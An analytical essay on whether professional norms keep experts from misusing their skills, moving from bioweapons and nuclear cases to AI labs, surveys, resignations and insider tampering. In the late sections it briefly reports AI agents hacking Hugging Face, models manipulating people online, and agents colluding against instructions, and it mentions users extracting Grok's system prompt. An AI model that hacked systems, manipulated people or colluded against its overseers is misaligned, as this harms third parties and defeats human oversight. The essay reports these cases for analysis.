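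If a field grows a hundredfold, its misuse rate must fall to a hundredth of its earlier level to keep the danger constant. In a field that grows by 20 percent a year, the rate would have to halve every 3.8 years. Growth may also raise the rate, because a supervisor can know 20 students well but not 200.

Several moderate protections can together prevent a lot of misuse. If selection, training, reporting and refusal each stopped half of the misuse that got past the others, they would reduce it sixteenfold, and the expected number of misusers in the largest field would fall from ten to about 0.6. But this assumes that the protections fail independently, and a laboratory that hires carelessly probably supervises carelessly too.

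When scientists report colleagues they suspect of misuse, most of the reports can be wrong, because nearly everyone is innocent. Suppose a field of 10,000 people has one misuser, and colleagues spot that person but wrongly suspect 1 percent of the others. They would report the one culprit and about 100 innocent people.

### Experts acting without a government

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), investigators looked into more than 1,000 people and concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. Genetic tests traced the spores to a flask that Ivins had created and maintained. Investigators ruled out everyone else with access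 to the flask, and found that Ivins had been in the laboratory at suspicious hours just before each posting. They thought he feared that his life's work was about to fail. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

Ivins was probably the culprit, but this has not been proven and the case remains disputed. The FBI asked the National Research Council to review its scientific work, and the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the genetic evidence fitted the FBI's account but did not rule out other sources. The reviewers took no position on anyone's guilt. Their chair, Alice Gast, told reporters the evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated", according to the Associated Press (2011). ProPublica's *New Evidence Disputes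 Case Against Bruce E. Ivins*, a joint investigation with Frontline and McClatchy, challenged parts of the case but left much of it intact.

If Ivins was guilty, both selection and reporting failed. CBS News' *Panel* reports that a court-ordered review found his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from holding a security clearance, and therefore from having access to anthrax. Ivins left that history off his medical forms. He named a psychiatrist he had seen, but the background investigators never interviewed her. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did anthrax suspect Ivins keep security clearance?* (2008) raises the possibility that his co-workers were reluctant to report his strange behaviour. Hindsight probably makes him look easier to spot than he was, since most people with a psychiatric history never harm anyone.

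Early in the investigation, many people did tell the FBI that they suspected somebody else, Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same laboratory. He had worked with access to the right strain of anthrax, seemed to know how an attack by post would work, and had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic used against the disease. The FBI's interest in him became widely known in 2002. The Department of Justice later cleared him completely, because he had never had access to the rooms where the flask was kept and had been taking the antibiotic for an infection.

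The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo is a clearer case of trained people turning to mass murder. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* notes that the group recruited bright students and graduates who wanted a more meaningful life. The head of its biological weapons programme had studied for a doctorate in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

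*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the group's weapons programmes, drawing on interviews with key members. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* uses that work to trace how the group became violent. It began as a yoga studio. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident, and the leader had the body secretly burned. Members then killed one of the dead man's friends, who wanted to leave the group, and later a lawyer, his wife and their one-year-old son. About a dozen people in the inner circle committed the crimes. Each crime seems to have made the next one easier, and it made leaving harder because they were all now guilty of a crime.

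By then the group's own norms had displaced those of science and medicine. Bleek finds that moral inhibitions seem to have had little effect on the group's move from killing individuals to attacking crowds. Many ordinary members worked in the weapons plants, probably often without knowing what the plants were for, and those who didn't know had no reason to refuse.

The group may also have benefited from outsiders' trust. Danzig and colleagues suspect that a contact at the virologist's old university gave him anthrax bacteria, though only a harmless vaccine strain. After one attempted attack in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the sarin attack two years later. As far as anyone knows, the group's biological attacks harmed no one, but this was because of incompetence rather than moral restraint.

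### Scientists working for governments

The Soviet Union employed scientists in weapons work on a far larger scale. It had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned biological weapons from 1975, but its programme kept growing in secret. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Kenneth Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director for science, put the whole programme at about 70,000 people, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Biopreparat had about 40,000 of them, including about 9,000 scientists and engineers. The Federation of American Scientists cites lower totals, and estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 of the scientists were experts on deadly pathogens.

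Scientists helped start the programme as well as staff it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes the role of the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo. Ovchinnikov knew that Soviet biology was far behind the West's and probably concluded that only a military purpose would quickly bring in the money to catch up. He supposedly said that the party would never pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal, but former weapons scientists nearly all agreed that he did more than anyone to win over the political leadership. Several thought he had no personal interest in weapons but wanted influence for himself and funding for the scientists he favoured, as many heads of institutes do.

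The Soviet biological weapons programme gave its staff a patriotic reason for their work. Every former weapons scientist whom Zilinskas and a co-author interviewed had attended briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The KGB told them that the United States was secretly developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. The United States had ended its programme in 1969. Some of the scientists found the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism but kept working.

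Open publication also helped the Soviet programme. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, reports that it benefited from two books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the American wartime programme, and apparently from technical reports that the US Department of Defense had carelessly published.

The first known defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989, some 17 years after the programme's major expansion began. If only one of about 9,000 scientists told the outside world in all that time, the norm of reporting was very weak. But fear must explain some of the obedience, because a Soviet scientist who spoke out risked far more than a career. In the 1930s the secret police arrested microbiologists and put them to work in prison laboratories, although some stayed on willingly after their release.

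Abdul Qadeer Khan shows how a single expert can volunteer his skills to a government. In 1972 Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch company that did work for Urenco, a European consortium that enriched uranium. According to Laufer (2005, *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*), he visited a secret enrichment plant within a week, and his employers let him return many times although he had no clearance. In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. Later that year Urenco's Dutch partner asked him to translate documents about more advanced centrifuges, which gave him 16 days of unsupervised access to the designs. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. The next year the prime minister gave him control of the country's uranium enrichment.

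Frits Veerman, a technician who worked with Khan, did what the norms of his profession required and reported his suspicions in the 1970s. He later lost his job. The Dutch whistleblowers' authority found that his dismissal was plausibly connected with his reports, according to the Dutch Interior Ministry's *Integriteitsbeleid openbaar bestuur en politie* (2022). The authority recognised him as a whistleblower in July 2020, seven months before he died. Boer, van der Keur and colleagues write in *A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology* (2004) that other colleagues of Khan's and former teachers had helped him, some deliberately and some unwittingly.

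Dutch intelligence had its own suspicions about Khan and began watching him soon after he started work. But Laufer reports that American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, so that they could keep monitoring him. A colleague's report is of little use if the people who receive it have other priorities.

Khan later supplied enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and reportedly received more than $100 million from Libya alone. After he confessed on television in 2004, Pakistan's president pardoned him. The government says he acted alone, but Khan has claimed that a former army chief knew about the North Korea deal, which the former chief denies. It is therefore unclear whether the later sales were insider misuse, state policy or something in between.

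### Attempts to hold back knowledge

Physicists tried to keep a dangerous discovery secret before any government asked them to. In early 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that splitting uranium atoms might set off a chain reaction and make enormously powerful bombs possible. In *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalls writing to Frédéric Joliot, the leading nuclear physicist in France, to suggest that British, French and American physicists discuss the subject only in private. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes what happened next.

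Enrico Fermi, Szilard's colleague in New York, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first proposed secrecy in January, because he thought a chain reaction unlikely. At a meeting in March he objected that scientists had a moral duty to publish. But he went along with the majority, and the New York group asked a journal to delay publishing their papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed a wider scheme. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists agreed, and so did a rival American group.

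Joliot refused in April. He believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees without much standing. His team could also lose credit and research money if others published first. A mistaken press report had convinced the French that the key result was already published. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official 1945 account, also identifies Joliot as the one who refused. One laboratory's refusal was enough to defeat the plan, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. Joliot's team published its next paper on 22 April, which prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

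A second attempt succeeded in 1940. That June, two physicists in California published a sensitive result without seeing its connection to weapons, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send him all papers related to fission, and a committee of physicists decided which to hold back. He promised authors eventual publication, with the original date and a note of thanks. Within weeks, American fission research had disappeared from the journals, with no government involvement. Fermi had already agreed to withhold a measurement of how carbon behaves in a reactor. German physicists later got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which was much scarcer.

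Weart thinks the war made this self-censorship possible. The design of the scheme must have helped too, since Breit needed only a few editors to agree, rather than every laboratory, and authors kept their claim to their discoveries. But the physicists wanted to keep knowledge from an enemy, not to prevent the weapon from being built. Szilard, who had worked hardest for secrecy, also helped persuade the American government to support fission research, and many of the same physicists went on to build the bomb.

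Biologists later held back from doing some research. In 1974 a group of prominent scientists called for a voluntary pause in certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could continue safely. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological* (2024) credits the meeting with preparing the way for responsible governance of the technology. In 1976 the American government issued safety guidelines that laboratories had to follow to receive its grants.

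As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause. It was short, few laboratories could do the experiments, and no war gave them a reason to break it. But Asilomar dealt with accidents, and its organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet leadership had already decided to use the same techniques to make more effective weapons. The norm restrained the scientists who had helped make it, and they were probably the least likely to misuse the technology.

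Computer security took longer to settle on a norm. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. It spread much faster than he had expected and disabled perhaps 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris said he had wanted to expose weak security. A friend sent out an anonymous apology with instructions for stopping the program, but the network was so clogged that few people received it in time. A court sentenced Morris to probation, community service and a fine. At the time, there was no customary way for someone who found security flaws to tell the computers' owners.

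Such a custom, called responsible disclosure, developed over the following decades. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows a fixed time, often 90 days, for a repair before publishing the details. The deadline stops companies from ignoring the problem, and the researcher still gets the credit, as Breit's authors did. Many companies also pay for reports. But criminals ignore the custom, intelligence agencies keep some flaws secret for their own use, and attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was.

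### How far to trust the record

Few experts in these cases misused their skills on their own initiative, but one government employed thousands of scientists in a banned programme. Part of the reason is that a government can choose whom to ask. If it needs 9,000 scientists and can approach 90,000, it can fill every post even if 90 percent refuse. It can also protect recruits from outsiders' disapproval by keeping the work secret. Nor does it have to make them give up most of their professional norms, since a weapons scientist can be honest about data, careful with safety and loyal to colleagues, and may be more useful as a result.

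Norms may be only part of the reason lone misuse is rare. Aum had millions of dollars and trained staff and still failed with biological weapons, which suggests that the work is difficult, as in the risk chain model described earlier. Computer crime, by contrast, is common, because an attack needs little equipment and the attacker can be in another country. Most of the culprits are not professional security researchers, so that profession's norms may work well among its members, but they do little about outsiders who acquire the same skills.

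The cases are also too few to give a reliable rate. Bleek counts only two known attempts outside governments to make and spread anthrax or other airborne biological weapons, those of Aum and of whoever sent the letters. There is one case of a professional misusing legitimate access if Ivins was guilty, and possibly none if he was innocent. A single observed case is compatible with a true rate anywhere from a fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times as high.

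Secrecy makes both counts too low. Nobody outside Aum recognised its biological attacks until the police investigated the sarin attack. The Soviet documents remain classified, and Zilinskas pointed out in an earlier article that the scientists who have spoken described only the nominally civilian part of the programme. The Ministry of Defence ran a larger and more important part. Leitenberg adds that nobody outside Russia knows when, or even whether, the programme completely ended. But secrecy can't easily explain such a large difference in scale. Ivins and Aum's inner circle total about 13 people, so lone misusers would outnumber Biopreparat's scientists only if hundreds had gone undiscovered for every known one.

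These figures measure the number of people involved, not the harm they caused. The best-known deaths from the Soviet programme were in Sverdlovsk in 1979, when an accidental release of anthrax killed more than 60 people. The anthrax letters and the Tokyo attack together killed 18.

The end of the Soviet Union provides the best test of whether weapons experts turn to misuse when their employer collapses. Many lost their income and status in the 1990s, and Western governments worried that they would sell their skills. Leitenberg found in 2014 that there had apparently been almost no proliferation, though American and European programmes had paid to convert many of the institutes to civilian work. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the risk is very low. If 1,000 to 2,000 pathogen experts went 22 years without a single case, the record covers 22,000 to 44,000 person-years. When there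 are no cases in N person-years, the data cannot rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a yearly rate as high as about 3 ÷ N. Over a 30-year career, that would be between about one expert in 500 and one in 250, or 20 to 40 times the rate of one in 10,000 assumed above.

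## Do the norms of AI researchers restrain misuse by their own members?

Training an AI model requires no licence, so no professional body can bar anyone from doing it, whereas a doctor who harms patients can lose the right to practise. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, has a code of ethics and can expel members who break it, but few employers would care. A researcher dismissed by one lab can join another. AI researchers therefore depend on informal restraints, such as conferences' standards for accepting papers, employers' rules and colleagues' refusal to do certain work.

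### Informal restraints

Open publication was long the field's strongest norm. It spread methods to anyone who could use them, but it let outsiders see what researchers were doing. OpenAI broke with it in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. Many researchers objected that the danger was exaggerated. Two young researchers published their own version that August, and OpenAI released the full model in November. One group's restraint failed because another group disagreed, as had happened with fission research in 1939.

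The leading labs have since become much more secretive, largely for commercial reasons. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its position. This secrecy keeps methods from outsiders who might misuse them, but it also prevents outsiders from learning about and objecting to experiments inside the labs.

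Conferences can reject papers on ethical grounds, but a rejection doesn't stop the research, and conferences have little power over research that companies keep to themselves. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to include a statement on the possible harms of their work, and ethics reviewers advised on papers that raised concerns. The organisers rejected only a handful of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds, and a year later they replaced the statement with a checklist.

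Company rules do more to stop a lone insider. Anthropic, for example, requires a second person's approval for some kinds of access to its model weights. But companies can change their own rules. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

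Staff have also protested together across companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages any one company from slowing down alone. So they asked the American government to prepare for a slowdown by supporting an international effort to create tools for pacing frontier AI development. The seniority of the signatories suggests that worrying about the risks is respectable inside the labs, but the statement doesn't commit them to refuse any work.

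### What researchers believe

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey emailed to 99,516 people who had published AI papers, in June and July 2024. It analyses 4,260 replies, more than three-quarters of them from people in universities and research organisations. Two-thirds of respondents thought developers should be responsible for what their AI systems do once people use them. Most wanted advanced models to be open source. Respondents were much less keen on government funding for military AI than for healthcare or education.

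When asked what worried them most, 10.6 percent of respondents described malicious use, 9.9 percent other misuse and 3.4 percent existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues define malicious use as deliberate harm by members of the public or criminals, and none of their categories is specifically about misuse by AI researchers. Some respondents may have had colleagues in mind, but the answers fit what O'Donovan and colleagues call a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for research and society for how people use it. Researchers who think this way are likely to watch their customers more closely than their colleagues.

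Researchers sound more alarmed in surveys that ask for probabilities. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half gave at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The group's own paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reports that 70 percent wanted the field to prioritise safety research more. Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) summarises the 2024 survey, in which more than half of 1,580 researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more and 72 percent wanted safety to have a higher priority.

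These results are compatible with the 3.4 percent figure, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still worry most about disinformation this year. But the wording may influence the answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions took the existential-risk point of view for granted. AI Impacts defends its method in its *FAQ*. It wrote to every author it could reach from a set of leading conferences and journals, and kept the topic vague in the invitation so that worried people would be no more likely to reply. It reports a 15 percent response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, but that includes everyone who started the questionnaire, and the replies they analysed came from about 4 percent of the people they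 invited.

In the 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 9 percent of respondents thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But the two questions differ, and a person can believe that AI is beneficial overall and still want it to arrive more slowly.

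AI researchers agree most clearly about refusing to work on weapons. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents very strongly opposed working on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision, and were less opposed to other military uses, such as logistics. The survey dates from 2019, and people who oppose such work in a survey may still accept a job doing it.

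Researchers agree much less about whether building AGI quickly is itself wrong. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine-learning experience, two-thirds of them academics. Although 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 percent thought such risks were generally overstated, and 35 percent thought people could always turn off an AI system that behaved badly. Respondents fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent that may escape control.

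Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. 63 percent knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

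The evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. The causation may also run the other way, with worried people reading more about safety. Field had participants read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology, and their views barely changed. Only 87 people got past this stage, too few to detect a small effect, but the result gives little reason to expect a training course to create a common norm. A researcher who is confident of being able to switch a system off has no reason to report a colleague for rushing to build it.

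### Those who accept being replaced

A few researchers don't accept that AI must leave humanity in charge. The best known is Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In his 2023 talk *AI Succession* and in later interviews, he argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it.

Sutton argues that AI will inevitably succeed humans. No authority speaks for all of humanity or can make everyone follow one plan, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power over time. He thinks people can choose to see AI systems as their offspring and take pride in what they achieve, and he compares this to parents, who hope their children will have good values but don't expect to control their lives. He considers the change from beings that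 reproduce to beings that others design one of the great transitions in the history of the universe.

The premise about authority resembles the unilateralist's curse, since one determined developer may be enough to bring about succession. But the lack of a global authority today doesn't prove that governments will never agree on limits. Even if succession were inevitable in the long run, people would still have reason to care whether it took ten years or 1,000, and whether anyone got hurt.

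Sutton has not proposed harming anyone, and accepting succession is not misuse. But his view removes one of the strongest reasons for caution, and the field doesn't treat it as disgraceful. Well after the talk, he was named a joint winner of the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Expecting AGI doesn't imply supporting succession. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable, but that doesn't show whether they would welcome being replaced. Those who agreed were, however, more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

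### Known cases of insider misuse

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, fired an intern for deliberately interfering with the training of AI models. According to press reports, colleagues had spent weeks trying to find out why their training runs kept going wrong. The company said the interference had affected only a research project, and denied rumours that it involved more than 8,000 chips and had cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

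ByteDance also reported the intern to their university and to industry associations, which is about as close as the field comes to removing someone from a professional register. The report had limited effect. That December, a paper the intern had led while at ByteDance won a best-paper award at NeurIPS. The organisers said the award committee judged papers on scientific merit without considering who wrote them. This protects unknown authors from prejudice, but it also means that one of the field's main rewards doesn't depend on conduct.

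Two cases in 2025 involved Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on Elon Musk's social network X. Grok's behaviour depends partly on a system prompt, written instructions the model receives before each conversation. In February users got Grok to reveal its prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking, and the company reversed the change.

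In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and modified the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, in violation of its policies. The company had not closed this gap after an earlier unauthorised change in February. It now promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

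In all three cases, people noticed because something visibly went wrong. Grok's answers were public, and the ByteDance team's training runs failed. We can therefore learn little from them about quieter misuse, such as someone slightly weakening a safety test or training a hidden loyalty into a model. Theft can also go unnoticed. Google discovered what Linwei Ding had taken only after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up.

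xAI said the May change to Grok was unauthorised, but it didn't name the person responsible or publish its evidence, and Musk had often posted about the same subject, so outsiders had to take the company's account on trust. The same edit would have broken no internal rule if a manager had approved it. Access controls and review can stop employees from making changes without permission, but they don't restrain the people who can approve those changes.

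### Does leaving weaken the norm?

Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Coxon thought the safety work was genuine but inadequate under such pressure, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

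Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon expected pressure to race would eventually force Anthropic to cut corners, but had never seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. Coxon was not reporting a colleague or a broken rule. Coxon also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. Fear of a rival had a similar effect on Soviet weapons scientists, although AI researchers, unlike them, can read about their competitors and are free to leave.

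Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A senior employee who can say this in public is in a far better position than Frits Veerman, who lost his job after reporting Khan, but being free to speak doesn't give an employee the power to stop a project.

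The next month, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *Bengio* (2026), an open letter to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. He told those who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He admitted that he had dismissed warnings for years because it was painful to think that his life's work could do harm, and he suspects that people at the labs are making the same mistake. He thinks safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship.

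Bengio concedes there are real reasons to stay at a lab, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. They can also see a dangerous experiment before it happens, and a lab may replace anyone who leaves with someone less cautious. According to Coxon, colleagues stayed because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Each person may be correct to believe this, but the belief can keep everyone in a race that few want.

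A simple calculation shows how resignations could weaken a lab's norms. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 employees would refuse to take part in a dangerous secret project, or would report it. Half of these objectors then resign, and the lab replaces them with people who would go along. If the project's staff are chosen at random from the lab's employees, the chance that they include at least one objector is as follows.

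| Employees the project needs | Before the resignations | After the resignations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Over 99.9% | 99% |
| 10 | 97% | 80% |
| 3 | 66% | 39% |
| 1 | 30% | 15% |

Departures hardly matter while a project needs dozens of people, but they matter a great deal once it needs only a few. The calculation overstates how much the norm restrains misuse, because whoever runs a secret project will choose people who seem willing. It also ignores any good that people do after they leave.

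AI researchers' norms can do a lot to restrain misuse by their colleagues. Coxon's public warning had more than 115 million views within two days. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any shares in the company would have vested, which makes it hard to dismiss the warning as a way to raise Anthropic's value, though Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes a move to the evaluator METR and argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Someone who knows how a lab works may be more useful to an independent evaluator than as one more worried employee. Researchers who leave could also join LawZero, a non-profit Bengio founded to build safer AI, so his letter is partly an invitation to potential recruits.

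The effect of a resignation also depends on the job. A lab that loses safety researchers can usually keep training models, with fewer people checking them, but a lab that loses experienced pretraining researchers loses skills it needs for its next model. If Luan is right that fewer than 150 people can direct a frontier training effort, a few dozen of them acting together could slow a lab more than hundreds of resignations among other staff. Bengio's appeal to everyone who puts safety first may mostly attract people whose departure would slow the companies least.

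The norm would probably work best if some cautious people stayed in jobs where they can see and stop misuse, and others joined outside evaluators with real access. This works for those who stay only if they can report what they see without ruining themselves. Until May 2024, OpenAI could threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. California's SB 53 now protects employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous way to report such risks. A pretraining researcher like Coxon may fall outside that protection.

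### How many people have to agree

A microbiologist may be able to misuse anthrax without help, but building a frontier model takes hundreds of people to prepare data, keep the chips running, design the training and test the result. Any of them may notice that the project's purpose has changed, and many could delay it by refusing to work. Norms therefore have more power to restrain AI researchers than they had to restrain Ivins, provided that the people involved know what they are working on.

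Secrecy can keep workers from knowing what their work is for, as it probably did for many at Aum's weapons plants. Engineers who repair a cluster don't need to know what a model is learning, and a lab that fears theft has good reason to tell each employee as little as possible. This protects against spies, but it also keeps honest employees from seeing the whole plan. Requiring two people to approve sensitive actions avoids some of this conflict, because it adds a witness without informing the entire company.

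Automation reduces the number of people whose consent a project needs. If AI agents took over most of the work, so that a project in the table above needed three people instead of 30, the chance of including an objector would fall from almost 100 percent to 66 percent, or to 39 percent if half of the objectors had already left. Agents already do much of the engineering, although those tested in 2026 still relied on people for judgement. The people who supply that judgement would be the last who could stop a project by refusing to work on it, and they are the people a lab's leaders choose most carefully.

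AI agents could also refuse to take part in misuse. A company might train them to reject orders to sabotage a safety test and to report whoever gives those orders. Thousands of copies of such an agent could watch far more of a lab's work than any group of colleagues. But the people who can order misuse may also be able to retrain the agents, which is why coups using AI are a concern. Current agents are also unreliable at upholding norms. Benton cites an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and others in which Anthropic's models manipulated people online. Bengio writes that agents have colluded with each other against explicit instructions.

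Norms restrain a lab's leaders least, because leaders decide who joins a project, how much each person knows and which actions count as authorised. They can also endorse a norm without following it. Bengio reports that Altman and Amodei gave the UN Security Council much the same warning as he did, including that AI development needs to slow down. He thinks that they and other leaders have done too little about it. Alexander argues that such warnings are sincere, since many of the leaders gave them before they had companies to promote. If so, the leaders share the norm, but competition is stopping them from acting on it.

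Lab leaders still depend on people who are hard to replace, and the field's strongest sanction is for enough of those people to threaten to resign. OpenAI's staff made this threat in November 2023, but they used it to reinstate Sam Altman over the objections of the board that was supposed to oversee him. Staff could use the same threat against a leader who misused AI if they found out in time and the lab still needed them.
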